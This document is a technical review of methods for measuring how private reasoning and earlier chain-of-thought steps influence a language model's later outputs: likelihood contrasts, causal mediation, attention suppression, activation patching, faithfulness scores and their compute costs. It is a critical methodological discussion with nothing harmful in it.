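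The researchers also asked the model which of nine concepts had been injected. With the best of 24 prompts, its late layers contained 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about the answer. "Programming" could be identified from these layers almost every time, but "cats" and "bread" never could. The injections were strong and artificial, so ordinary private reasoning may leave a much fainter trace.

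### Influence through the choice of words

The proposer's private reasoning determines what it says publicly, and the verifier responds to those words. This is probably the most obvious kind of influence, but the likelihood test leaves it out by holding the public words fixed.

Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and the part that doesn't. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin itself affects the disease being treated. The controlled direct effect is the drug's effect with aspirin held at a chosen dose. The natural direct effect is the drug's effect with aspirin held at the dose each patient would have taken without the drug. The natural indirect effect is the effect, without the drug, of changing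 each patient's aspirin from that dose to the dose they would have taken with the drug.

In the role experiment, the private block is the cause and the public words are the mediator. Write S(x, p) for the log-likelihood of B's text after private block x and public words p, and P_X for the words that followed the original block X. The natural direct effect of replacing X with the donor X′ is

$$\text{NDE}(X \to X') = S(X', P_X) - S(X, P_X)$$

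This is the total influence delta with its sign reversed. It is also a controlled direct effect, with the words fixed to those A actually used. Pearl notes that natural effects are usually hard to measure in people, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. With a language model, a researcher can make both observations by running it again with everything else unchanged.

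The delta is a direct effect when the public words are treated as the mediator, because it bypasses the choice of words. Lorup calls the same influence indirect because B can't access the private tokens and can only get their content from the hidden states of public ones. The two descriptions are consistent because they use different mediators.

To see how much the test can miss, suppose the donor block assumes that the visitor needs only two rides and concludes that single tickets are cheaper. A proposer with this block would have said "Buy single tickets". The table gives invented probabilities for the reply "Yes, the pass is cheaper".

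| Private block | Public words | Probability of the reply | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Buy the day pass | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| Donor | Buy the day pass | 0.15 | −1.90 |
| Original | Buy single tickets | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| Donor | Buy single tickets | 0.001 | −6.91 |

The likelihood test compares the first two rows and gives a total delta of 0.69 nats. The natural indirect effect is the fall of 3.40 nats between the first and third rows. If the donor block could also change the public words, the reply's log-probability would fall from −1.20 to −6.91, a total effect of 5.70 nats, and the likelihood test would capture only about 12% of it.

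The two separate effects add up to 4.09 nats and not 5.70, because the private block matters more after one statement than after the other. Pearl proves a relation that holds even when effects interact in this way:

$$\text{TE}(X \to X') = \text{NDE}(X \to X') - \text{NIE}(X' \to X)$$

Here TE is the total effect, and the last term is the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from the donor back to the original. In the example, we calculate that term by keeping the donor block and changing the words from "Buy single tickets" to "Buy the day pass", which raises the log-probability by 5.01. The total effect is then −0.69 − 5.01 = −5.70.

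Measuring the total effect in a real system would require the model to write a new public statement after each donor block. The researcher could still keep B's reply fixed, but the test would no longer isolate the hidden states.

Researchers have already applied these terms to the internal parts of language models. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) measures natural direct and indirect effects to study the role of model components. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) changes an internal value and measures the total effect by letting the change spread through the network, and the direct effect by letting it reach the output only by the direct path. Lorup's test changes a piece of text instead, so it is simpler to run but shows less precisely where in the network the influence travels.

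### Cutting the path

The A-to-B influence could have come from the hidden states of public words, or from a fault in the mask that left another route open. To distinguish these, Lorup rescored all the comparisons with the usual mask plus an extra restriction, the graph cut. The graph cut stopped public tokens from attending to the private tokens that could pass content into them, and left the rest of the attention to public text unchanged.

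All 13,734 deltas became exactly zero. The underlying scores were ordinary, ranging from about 0.05 to 0.90 nats per token with a mean of about 0.4. Lorup concludes that the blocked connections carried the entire measured signal.

The zero deltas follow from the design, as Lorup partly acknowledges. If the cut removes every route from the private block to the target, the private block plays no part in computing the target's score, so the score does not change. The deltas would also be zero for an untrained model with random weights.

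The control is still a good check on the software. If the mask had let some position in B's text attend to A's private tokens, or if a formatting marker between the blocks had passed along those tokens' content, many of the scores would have differed. The zeros are therefore evidence that B had no direct access to the tokens, and that any influence in the main run had to go through the connections that the cut removed. They also show that the scoring had no random rounding differences, so rounding can't explain the small B-to-A deltas if the main run used the same settings.

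The control doesn't show what passes along the path. The hidden states of "Buy the day pass" might contain the price comparison, or only the private block's subject, its style, or how confident the proposer seemed. Most donors came from other problems, so a trace of the subject alone could change the score. With the cut in place, the delta would be zero in all these cases.

More selective changes could distinguish them. One option is a donor that also recommends the day pass but gives convenience as the reason. If this swap made "cheaper" less likely, the hidden states probably carried the price comparison, since the subject and the recommendation would be unchanged. Another option is to run the donor prefix but restore the original hidden state of a single public word, to see how much of the delta disappears. Restoring the hidden states of all the public words would again give a delta of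 zero by construction.

### Encoding the public text again

A further comparison would be to run the model afresh on only the question and the public statement, so that the hidden states hold no trace of the private block, and then score B's text. If ℓ_text is the NLL after this text-only prefix, the influence delta splits into two parts:

$$\ell_{\text{cf}} - \ell_{\text{nat}} = (\ell_{\text{text}} - \ell_{\text{nat}}) + (\ell_{\text{cf}} - \ell_{\text{text}})$$

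The first part is how much the original block's trace helped compared with no trace, and the second is how much the donor's trace hurt. In the bus-ticket example, "cheaper" had probability 0.5 after the original block, 0.3 with no trace and 0.05 after the instructions for boiling eggs. The original trace therefore accounts for 0.51 of the 2.30 nats, and the egg instructions account for the other 1.79. If Lorup's deltas had a similar split, most of the measured influence would come from the donors.

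The graph-cut runs already contain nearly this measurement. With the cut in place, nothing that affects the score can read the private block, so the block only takes up positions. The score under the natural prefix is then close to a text-only score with the original positions kept. Lorup reports that these scores differed from the uncut ones in more than 99% of cases, but doesn't report the size or direction of the differences. The average difference would estimate the first part, though Lorup cautions that the control isn't meant to represent ordinary use.

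Even with that number, NLL may rise because the model has lost useful information or because it is unused to public statements whose hidden states contain no private reasoning. Unfamiliarity can have a large effect. In *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling* (2024), a model's average accuracy was 49.9% when it had to read separately processed passages. After 500 to 1,000 steps of further training in this format, it reached 70.0%, as good as the original model. The passages were still processed separately, so most of the initial loss came from the unfamiliar format. A fair text-only comparison may therefore need a model that has had some training with the private block cut off.

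*KVCOMM* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2025) notes that in typical systems with several agents, each agent processes an incoming message from scratch in its own context. The sender's hidden states never reach the receiver, so the sender's private reasoning can influence the receiver only through the words the sender chooses. Lorup's indirect channel exists only where the roles share hidden states, for example when one model writes both roles in a single sequence.

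Systems that reuse stored vectors to save time can make this distinction less clear. Ye and colleagues found that the same shared text had very different stored vectors after different prefixes. Their method reuses the vectors and adds an estimated correction for the receiver's context. An imperfect correction could leave a trace of the original context, which a likelihood test might detect.

### Other models and other layouts

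All of Lorup's results come from one architecture, and the three checkpoints share most of their training. The A-to-B rate was about 1.7 times as high for the second and third checkpoints as for the first, and the B-to-A rate about three times as high. These differences are hard to explain because Lorup deliberately left out most of the architectural and training details as irrelevant to the method, including what changed in training between checkpoints. The exact rates probably won't carry over to other models, but the route through hidden states should exist in any transformer where a later role can attend to public tokens that have attended to private ones.

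Lorup suggests that the test would also suit the models in *Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which are trained to read and write several streams of text at once, such as the user's words, the model's reasoning and its reply. Each token can attend to everything earlier in every stream, so tokens in the reply can attend directly to the reasoning, and a simple swap would mix direct and indirect influence. Separating them would require an extra mask between the reasoning and the reply.

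Differences in donor length would be easier to handle than in Lorup's system. Each stream has its own position counter, so a longer donor in the reasoning stream wouldn't shift the positions in the reply. A control that should give exactly zero would also be useful, because Su and colleagues speed up training with an approximation that lets some tokens attend to other streams at the same time step, which their strict mask would forbid. They consider this leakage harmless. Changing only the tokens at that time step and scoring the reply would show whether the leakage has a measurable effect.

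## Measuring influence between steps of reasoning

The same comparison works inside a chain of thought, with an earlier step as the upstream block and a later step as the target. Suppose a model choosing the bus ticket writes: "Four singles cost 12 euros. The pass costs 9, which is 3 less. So the pass saves 3 euros." We might want to know how much the conclusion depends on the 12-euro calculation.

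The conclusion is allowed to draw on earlier steps, so their influence on it is not a leak. Measuring the influence of a single step is difficult because the conclusion can draw on all of them at once, and a chain of reasoning may have more than a hundred sentences. Researchers have tried hiding a step from later tokens, overwriting its hidden states and corrupting its text.

### Hiding a sentence from later ones

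Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, use a method called attention suppression. They run the model over a finished chain of thought and record its predictions at every position. Then they run it over the same text with a mask that stops all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer. Write Kᵤ⁽ⁱ⁾ for the KL divergence between the two predictions at token u when the mask hides sentence i. The influence of sentence i on a later sentence j is

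$$I(i \to j) = \frac{1}{|S_j|} \sum_{u \in S_j} \log K_u^{(i)}$$

where S_j is the set of tokens in sentence j. Taking logarithms before averaging gives less weight to single tokens with very large shifts. If two tokens have divergences of 0.01 and 1, their ordinary mean is about 0.5, but averaging the logarithms corresponds to a divergence of 0.1. In "So the pass saves 3 euros", hiding the calculation might affect only the "3", and this kind of average would partly mask such a concentrated effect.

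Suppression resembles deleting the sentence, except that the sentence keeps its positions, so the text after it doesn't shift. Suppression also needs no substitute text, which could add content of its own.

Bogdan and colleagues state two assumptions that the method makes. The first is that token probabilities capture what a sentence means. This can fail if suppressing a sentence only changes which wording the model prefers, for example from "the pass saves 3 euros" to "you save 3 euros with the pass". The second is that suppressing a sentence doesn't make the model behave abnormally. The paper lists this as a limitation, because models don't normally process text in which a sentence is present but unreadable. Unfamiliar masks can do a lot of damage by themselves, as they did with the separately processed passages.

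A large divergence also doesn't show that the hidden sentence supported what the model went on to write. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) used suppression on addition problems with three successive training checkpoints of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The 202 chains of thought contained 5,598 sentences, headings and other short units. Hiding a unit in the last fifth of the reasoning changed the predictions for the final answer by an average KL divergence of 0.29 to 0.49 nats, depending on the checkpoint. For earlier units, the average was at most about 0.11 nats.

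Yet the log-probability of the answer itself rose slightly on average, wherever the hidden unit was. The average can rise because the answers were fixed texts, some written by a different checkpoint from the one scoring them. It is therefore worth checking the signed shift as well before interpreting a high suppression score as "the answer relied on this step".

### Agreement with resampling

To validate suppression, Bogdan and colleagues compared it with resampling. The model writes many new continuations after the original sentence, and many more in which a sentence with a different meaning takes its place. The resampling score is the difference in how often something close to the later sentence turns up:

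$$R(i \to j) = P(j \text{ recurs} \mid i \text{ kept}) - P(j \text{ recurs} \mid i \text{ replaced})$$

The comparison used 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten hard maths problems. The chains averaged 144 sentences. The two scores correlated positively in 19 of the 20 chains, with a mean rank correlation of 0.20 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.27). For pairs of sentences fewer than five apart, the mean was 0.34 (0.27 to 0.40).

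These correlations are weak. Squaring them suggests that one ranking accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other, or 12% for nearby sentences. Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement substantial, because resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. Suppression is meant to measure the direct effect of one sentence on another, while resampling measures the total effect, including any effect that passes through the sentences in between.

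In the bus-ticket chain, resampling and suppression can give very different results. If resampling replaced the opening sentence with "Four singles cost 8 euros", the model would probably no longer write that the pass is 3 euros less or reach the same conclusion, so the total effect is large. Suppressing the opening sentence leaves the words "which is 3 less" in place, so the model can copy the number from there into the conclusion, and the measured effect may be tiny.

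Resampling can also miss an influence that suppression would detect. Without the opening sentence, the model might do the same calculation a sentence later and reach the same conclusion, which would give a resampling score near zero. But in the original chain, the model may have taken the 12 directly from the opening sentence when it wrote "which is 3 less".

The low correlation has a good explanation, but that explanation weakens the validation, because if we expect the scores to differ, a correlation of 0.20 is about as compatible with a poor measure of direct effects as with a good one. The scores also differ in how they treat sign. In one chain about page numbers, a sentence that totalled the 4s reduced the chance of a later recheck by 0.22. Resampling records this as a negative effect, but a KL divergence can't distinguish it from a positive one.

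Suppression measures some indirect influence as well as direct influence. The mask hides the opening sentence from every later token, so it also changes the hidden states of "which is 3 less", which the conclusion attends to. Suppression therefore excludes influence through the choice of words but includes influence through the hidden states of intermediate sentences, much as Lorup's test did for two roles. *CASE* (2026), a paper on making chains of thought more faithful, analyses a narrower mask that blocks only the answer's attention to the instructions. It proves that the answer can then depend on the instructions only through the states of the reasoning tokens and earlier answer tokens. A strictly direct score would likewise hide the opening sentence from the conclusion alone.

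### Distance and known dependencies

Two scores can also correlate just because both are higher for sentences that are close together. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give some reason to worry about this in *ReasoningFlow*. For each step in a chain of thought, they labelled the earlier steps it builds on, such as the premises of a deduction. Language models did most of the labelling, after human annotators had agreed closely on 31 chains.

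They then ran suppression on two 32-billion-parameter models, using competition maths and science questions. The scores predicted the labelled links better than chance, but not significantly better than linking every step to its nearest predecessors. The researchers also inspected 30 of the highest-scoring pairs that had no labelled link, and found that only 23% were labelling mistakes.

A mismatch with the labels doesn't prove that suppression is wrong, because the labels describe the logic of the text and the model may have computed its words in some other way. The success of the nearest-step rule is a bigger problem. Dalton also found that suppression effects drop sharply with distance. If resampling effects do the same, distance alone would produce a positive correlation between the two scores. Comparing only pairs the same distance apart would show whether distance alone explains the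 correlation. The higher correlation among sentences fewer than five apart is mildly reassuring, since distance varies less there, but it still ranges from one sentence to four.

Position also matters when researchers combine a sentence's effects into one number. *OBC-Prune* (2026), which uses suppression to weight sentences when shrinking a reasoning model, averages the KL divergence over all later tokens, then subtracts a correction on the grounds that early sentences have more later text to influence. But an average already accounts for the amount of later text. If influence fades with distance, averaging would favour late sentences, because all the text after them is close by.

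A task with known dependencies, such as addition, is a better test of suppression. To add a column of digits, the model needs the carry from the previous column. Dalton found that sentences applying a carry had high suppression scores in the two later checkpoints, while sentences that restated the problem or only added formatting had low scores in all three checkpoints. This is probably the best evidence that suppression responds to content.

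Dalton also let the models write new continuations with the mask still in place, and counted how often the relevant digit of a previously correct answer changed. Hiding a sentence that applied a carry disrupted answers only slightly more than hiding a random sentence. The sentence before it often stated the carry too, so the model could still recover it. Hiding both sentences disrupted the final checkpoint significantly more than hiding a random pair. This is the same redundancy problem as with the two constraints that both implied French.

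The earliest checkpoint had lower suppression scores than the final one but showed a similar amount of disruption when it wrote its own continuation. However, the difference from random pairs was within the margin of error. Dalton suggests that shifts which look small on a fixed text may build up when the model continues from its own words. A low suppression score therefore doesn't mean that the sentence was unnecessary.

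Bogdan and colleagues mainly used suppression for a case study, in which the model was asked how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first got 20, then got 19 by another method, noticed the discrepancy, and eventually explained that leading zeros don't count. The suppression scores had local peaks linking the first doubt to the 19-digit result, and that result to the question of why the answers differed. These links make sense, but the researchers picked them out of a single chain whose text they could read, so the case study illustrates the method more than it tests it.

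### Reasoning steps without words

Some models reason in hidden states instead of text, so there is no sentence to hide. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* studies two such designs, each with six latent steps. Coconut uses the final hidden state of one step as the input to the next, without choosing a word. CODI learns to match the hidden states of a model that writes out its reasoning.

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* replaces the vector at step t with zeros and lets the later steps recompute. It then stops the reasoning at a later step s and scores the correct answer y* from there. The entry for the two steps in the influence matrix is

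$$W_{t,s} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y^*|} \sum_{u=1}^{|y^*|} D_{\text{KL}}\Big(p^{(s)}(\cdot \mid y^*_{<u}) \,\Big\|\, p^{(s)}_{\text{do}(t)}(\cdot \mid y^*_{<u})\Big)\right], \qquad t < s$$

where p⁽ˢ⁾ gives the normal predictions at step s, "do(t)" marks the predictions after the change at step t, and the average runs over the test questions. The target is the same correct answer at every step. The matrix therefore shows how a change at step t affects the answer as read from step s, which isn't necessarily how much it changes step s itself.

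For comparison, the researchers divided ordinary written reasoning into up to six steps and built the same matrix. One summary they used is locality, the share of total influence that falls between neighbouring steps:

$$\text{locality} = \frac{\sum_{t} W_{t,t+1}}{\sum_{t<s} W_{t,s}}$$

A pure chain has a locality of 1. If influence were equal across all 15 pairs of steps, locality would be 0.33. On school maths problems, written reasoning had a locality of at least 0.6 with every model, and its strongest links mostly joined neighbours. Latent reasoning was much less local. Many of its strongest links skipped steps, and in Coconut they often ran from an early step straight to the last.

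The matrix can't quite support this conclusion, because it measures total effects. After a change at step 1, steps 2 to 5 also recompute, so the effect on step 6 may have passed through all of them. The effect might not show up at those steps because the answer isn't readable there yet. This is quite plausible, since on the maths problems the number of questions with a readable correct answer often kept growing up to the sixth step. Showing a real bypass would require changing step 1 while holding steps 2 to 5 at their original values.

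The comparison with written reasoning has a further problem, because the paper doesn't explain how its edit reaches later written steps. It represents each written step by the last layer's hidden state at the step's final token. In an ordinary transformer, that state is used only to predict the next token. Later positions attend to states from lower layers, so changing the last layer's state can't affect them while the text stays fixed. The near-chain pattern could partly reflect how the edit spreads.

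Zeros are also an unnatural input. The researchers tried five other replacements, including average vectors and added noise, and found that mostly the same steps mattered most for the final answer. But they checked this by counting changed answers, which doesn't show whether the influence matrix would also look the same.

### When the model settles on an answer

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* also asks when a latent-reasoning model commits to an answer. The researchers sampled repeated runs on yes-or-no questions and kept the questions that produced both answers. At each step they took the smaller of the two answer probabilities:

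$$SS(t) = \min\big(p_{\text{yes}}(t),\, p_{\text{no}}(t)\big)$$

This score is 0.5 when the answers are equally likely and close to zero when one dominates. The score was low from the start when measured with teacher forcing, which suggests that the model's answer is fixed early. It was much higher when measured with a probe, a tool for reading information out of hidden states, and dropped clearly only at the last step.

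One interpretation is that the hidden states still support both answers after the output has started to favour one. But the paper describes the probe in one place as the model's own next-token probabilities in a fixed context and in another as a separately trained classifier. If it was a classifier, a score near 0.5 might only mean that it couldn't predict which answer was coming, which wouldn't be evidence that the hidden states supported both.

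Even a successful probe can find information that the model doesn't use in that form. In Dalton's addition experiments, simple classifiers could read the carries from the hidden states of both the first and the final checkpoint. But in 64 test pairs, when Dalton copied in states from a problem with the opposite carry, the model never gave the answer that the new carry implied. The teacher-forced score does measure how probable the model makes one answer relative to the other, but only for the fixed wording the researchers use.

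### Replacing the reasoning with states from another run

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, measure how much an answer depends on the whole block of reasoning before it. They run the model on a prompt with reasoning, x, and on the same prompt without it. They then copy hidden states from the run without reasoning into the reasoning positions of the other run, and record how far the log-probability of a fixed answer y falls:

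$$d_R = \max\big(0,\; \log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x^{\text{patched}})\big)$$

The second term comes from the run with the copied states. The control drop, d_N, uses the same formula with an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning. The reasoning-mediated influence, which the paper calls CMI, is

$$\text{CMI} = \frac{\max(0,\; d_R - d_N)}{d_R + d_N}$$

If the two drops add up to less than one millionth, the paper divides by one millionth instead to avoid dividing by zero. Subtracting the control is meant to remove the damage that any patch would do. The clamps at zero prevent a random rise in the answer's probability from counting as dependence.

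The ratio discards the size of the effect. Drops of 3 nats for the reasoning and 1 for the control give a CMI of 0.5, and so do drops of 0.3 and 0.1. If both drops are 3 nats, the CMI is zero, even though patching the reasoning made the answer 20 times less likely. The clamps also count a patch that makes the answer more likely as having no effect, so the CMI misses reasoning that lowered the answer's likelihood. A CMI of zero is therefore weak evidence that the answer was independent of the reasoning.

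The main test used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, on eight items. In three of them, both the reasoning and the reference answer were wrong.

| Item | Reference answer | CMI | Log-probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (23 + 17) × 3 | 120 | 0.080 | −21.0 |
| (15 − 7) × 4 | 32 | 0.000 | −24.8 |
| (9 + 8) × 2 | 38 (wrong) | 0.125 | −21.6 |
| Oldest of three people | Alice | 0.367 | −21.4 |
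| Oldest of three people | Bob (wrong) | 0.564 | −19.4 |
| Three mislabelled boxes | Contents of each box | 0.000 | −22.7 |
| Country whose capital is Paris | France | 0.000 | −12.3 |
| Country whose capital is Paris | Paraguay (wrong) | 0.000 | −16.5 |

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues report a mean CMI of 0.166 and a maximum of 0.375, but the values they list for the eight items have a mean of 0.142 and a maximum of 0.564. They conclude that answers often bypass the reasoning, especially on factual questions, where the CMI was zero.

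The last column casts serious doubt on this. A log-probability of −12.3 means the model gave "France" a probability of about 5 in a million after a question about the capital of France. The probability of "32" was about 2 in 100 billion. Even a small model should give "France" a high probability here, so the program was probably scoring text that the model would hardly ever write at that point.

A possible reason is that the printed prompts already end with the answer, for example "Final answer: France", both with and without the reasoning. If the program scored the reference answer after that text, it measured how likely the model was to repeat itself. The model could also have copied the answer from the prompt without using the reasoning. Either problem could produce a low CMI even in a model that normally depends heavily on its reasoning.

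It is also unclear what the patch put in place of the reasoning. The prompt without reasoning is shorter and has no corresponding tokens, and the paper doesn't explain how it matched the positions. The reported CMI is also an average over layers, so a low value doesn't rule out a strong effect in particular layers. The first arithmetic item averaged only 0.08 but reached the maximum of 1 in some layers, though a ratio of 1 may come from quite a small drop. With these problems and only eight items, the experiment provides very little evidence about how often models ignore their reasoning.

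### Making scores comparable across models

A shift of one nat may mean something different in a model that is usually certain than in one that rarely is. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) try to correct for this in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* with a measure called normalised logit-difference decay (NLDD). They corrupt one step of a correct chain of thought, for example by changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32", and cut off everything after it. The corrupted step must be within two tokens of the original's length, and the change must not make the text much less probable under the model.

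They then compare the logit of the correct answer, ℓ(y), with the highest logit of any other token:

$$LD = \frac{\max_{\text{correct}} \ell(y) - \max_{\text{other}} \ell(y')}{S} \qquad \text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|}$$

The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the numerator of the first fraction is in nats. S is the typical spread of the model's logits. It divides every term in the second formula and cancels out, although the paper presents it as what makes models comparable. NLDD therefore expresses the loss as a percentage of the model's original margin.

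NLDD is a reasonable measure, but small changes can produce large values when the original margin is small. A fall from 10 nats to 5 gives an NLDD of 50, while a fall from 0.2 to −0.2 gives 200. The paper excludes only margins within a millionth of zero, which will remove almost no cases.

Ye and colleagues tested three models with 100 samples per task. The tasks were naming the next closing bracket in a sequence (Dyck-n), deciding whether a statement follows from invented rules (PrOntoQA), and school maths (GSM8K). The table gives the mean NLDD with 95% intervals.

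| Model | Brackets | Invented rules | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6 (−0.2 to 2.1) | 20.6 (18.5 to 23.1) | 96.7 (69.4 to 122.3) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 8.0 (5.9 to 9.4) | 84.3 (82.0 to 85.7) | 96.1 (72.2 to 118.7) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.4 (9.8 to 14.6) | −52.5 (−58.0 to −46.5) | 61.5 (51.5 to 73.6) |

On school maths, corrupting and cutting the reasoning removed most of the margin in all three models. On the invented rules, Gemma answered 99% of questions correctly, yet the intervention made it more confident in the right answer. The researchers take this as a sign that Gemma had already computed the answer and that its reasoning interfered. The bracket results are harder to use because the paper reports both that it kept only samples with correct answers and that Gemma got none of the bracket problems right.

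Cutting off the later steps makes all these scores ambiguous. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low NLDD at a step could mean either that the model didn't rely on that step or that the steps before it were already enough. Gemma's negative scores might also come from losing the later steps rather than from the corruption.

The paper also reports that NLDD peaks 70% to 85% of the way through the chain, at a step it calls the "reasoning horizon". In its figures, however, the peak ranges from 63% to 100%, and only three of the nine combinations of model and task fall inside the stated range. For Llama and DeepSeek on the invented rules, NLDD peaked at the last step, so there was no later decline to observe.

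Copying could also produce a late peak. If the last visible step contains a wrong number, the model may repeat it as the answer, even if it would have answered differently with the full chain. Cutting the chain at the same point without corrupting anything would show how much of the score comes from the missing steps. The rest would be the effect of the error.

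## The cost in forward passes

An influence delta takes two forward passes, one with the natural prefix and one with the counterfactual prefix. A matched control, such as Lorup's graph cut, needs another pass with each prefix. Lorup ran 13,734 contrasts, each with a control, for a total of about 54,900 passes.

| Measurement | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| One contrast | 2 |
| One contrast with a matched control | 4 |
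| One block replaced by k donors in turn | k + 1 |
| Each of n blocks removed in turn | n + 1 |
| Influence of each of n reasoning steps on every later step | n + 1 |

The step-to-step matrix takes no more forward passes than the removals because one pass gives predictions at every position. A researcher can hide one sentence and measure the effect on all later sentences at once. For a chain of 144 sentences, 145 passes cover all 10,296 pairs.

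The count of passes leaves out the compute used to generate the texts. Lorup's model had to write 7,500 exchanges before scoring could start. For most of the B-to-A contrasts, it also had to write an extra turn for the proposer, adding about 5,700 to 6,600 turns.

The natural pass is sometimes unnecessary. A model computes the probability of every token when it generates the target, so a program that saves the log-probabilities already has the natural score. The saved values must come from before any temperature or top-p adjustment. Rounding can also differ slightly between generation and scoring, so running the natural pass is probably still worthwhile when measuring small effects.

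### A worked example

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition:

$$\text{operations} \approx 2 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}$$

Suppose a model with seven billion parameters reads 500 tokens of context, a 1,000-token private block and a 100-token public statement, and the target has 300 tokens. The donor block is as long as the original.

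| Text | Tokens computed, natural pass | Tokens computed, counterfactual pass |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 500 | 0 (reused) |
| Private block | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Public statement | 100 | 100 |
| Target | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 1,900 | 1,400 |

The two passes process 3,300 tokens in total, which takes about 4.6 × 10¹³ operations. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would finish in about 0.12 seconds. At these lengths, 54,900 passes with no reuse would take about an hour. The rule leaves out the part of attention that compares pairs of positions, which adds only a few per cent at 1,900 tokens for a typical model of this size.

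The second pass can reuse vectors from the first pass's key-value cache instead of recomputing them for the context. The vectors at each position depend only on the token there and the tokens before it, so two texts have the same vectors up to the first token where they differ.

In this example caching saves only 500 of 3,800 tokens, or 13%, because the private block comes early and the program must recompute everything after it. That includes the public words, whose hidden states differ between the two runs. If the program reused the vectors for "Buy the day pass" from the natural run, they would still depend on the original private block. In a system like Lorup's, where the mask hides the private block from the verifier, this mistake would make every A-to-B delta zero, however strong the influence was.

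The graph-cut control adds two passes, but they can take much less compute than full ones. For the A-to-B direction, the cut changes only what the public statement and later text can attend to. The vectors for the context and both private blocks stay valid, so the program has to recompute only the last 400 tokens of each run. This adds 24% to the compute for the contrast instead of doubling it.

### Scoring compared with resampling

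Resampling needs far more tokens. Bogdan and colleagues generated 100 continuations from the start of each sentence in a chain of thought. Their average chain had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. If a continuation is about as long as the text it replaces, it has about 2,100 tokens on average, so one chain requires

$$144 \times 100 \times 2{,}100 \approx 30 \text{ million generated tokens}$$

Attention suppression on the same chain requires running the model over 4,208 tokens once per sentence, for a total of about 0.6 million scored tokens, a fiftieth as many. Caching the text before each hidden sentence would roughly halve the count.

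Even 100 continuations give fairly rough estimates. The standard error is up to 5 percentage points for a proportion and up to 7 for the difference between two such proportions. Halving the error takes four times as many continuations. Often fewer than 100 are usable, because Bogdan and colleagues leave out continuations whose new sentence is too similar to the original. A likelihood score has no sampling error for the text it scores.

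Generating a token usually takes longer than scoring one, even though both require about the same number of operations. To generate each token, the processor has to fetch all of the model's weights from memory. A seven-billion-parameter model stored in 16-bit numbers occupies 14 gigabytes. With memory that delivers 3 terabytes per second, each fetch takes nearly 5 milliseconds, so generating 300 tokens takes about 1.4 seconds. The processor from the earlier example can score 300 tokens in about 10 milliseconds because it uses each fetched weight for all of them at once.

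Generating many continuations in parallel narrows this gap, since they can share each fetch. Resampling suits this well because all 100 continuations start from the same prefix. The program still has to read a separate, growing cache for each continuation, so some of the gap remains.

Researchers who lack the compute for resampling sometimes use a likelihood score instead. In *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, He and Li (2026) estimated how much each reasoning step of a small student model changed its chance of reaching the right answer. They ran 128 continuations from before each step, 128 from after it, and 128 after replacing it with a teacher model's step. For 30,000 steps, that is up to 11.5 million continuations.

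He and Li's measure takes less compute. It adds a fixed phrase and the correct answer after each reasoning step, and records the average probability of the answer's tokens. To avoid many passes over overlapping text, they put all the copies of the answer at the end of the chain and run the model once. A custom mask lets each copy attend only to the problem, the reasoning up to its own step and its own earlier tokens. They also give each copy the position numbers it would have had directly after that step. The complete training method, including these scores, took 2% to 8% longer than ordinary training from a teacher.

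This kind of packing works because adding an answer at the end leaves the reasoning unchanged. Replacing a step changes the hidden states of all the text after it, so each replacement still needs its own forward pass over that text.

The change in the answer's probability takes less compute to measure than the resampled effect of a step, but the two correlated only modestly, at 0.25 in successful solutions and 0.21 in failed ones. Some of the disagreement comes from noise in the resampling. With 128 continuations on each side, the standard error of a difference can reach 0.06, while the mean effect of a step in successful solutions was only 0.032. It is unclear how much closer the agreement would be with more continuations.

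### Fewer and cheaper passes

Leave-one-out scoring takes a lot of compute when the context has many parts, since both the number of forward passes and the length of each pass grow. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways to reduce the compute needed to find which sentences or paragraphs of a source text influenced a model's answer to a question. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) includes *AttriBoT*'s leave-one-out score among the methods it tests.

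Caching helps more here than in a single contrast. The program can reuse its computation for the text before the removed sentence, which on average is about half of the context. Liu and colleagues estimated a speedup of 2 times but measured 1.6, likely in part because their estimate leaves out the answer, which every pass still has to process. Caching changes the scores only through rounding.

Grouping reduces the number of passes. The program removes whole paragraphs first, keeps only the paragraphs whose removal made the answer much less likely, and then removes single sentences from this shorter text. Take a document with ten paragraphs of five sentences, and suppose the program keeps two paragraphs. Not counting the passes over the complete texts, the cost in processed sentences is

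$$\underbrace{10 \times 45}_{\text{paragraphs}} + \underbrace{10 \times 9}_{\text{sentences}} = 540 \qquad \text{instead of} \qquad 50 \times 49 = 2{,}450$$

The saving depends on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentences' scores. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs, the correlation between the two was 0.97. Redundancy is a problem here too, because if two paragraphs state the same fact, the program could drop both before scoring their sentences.

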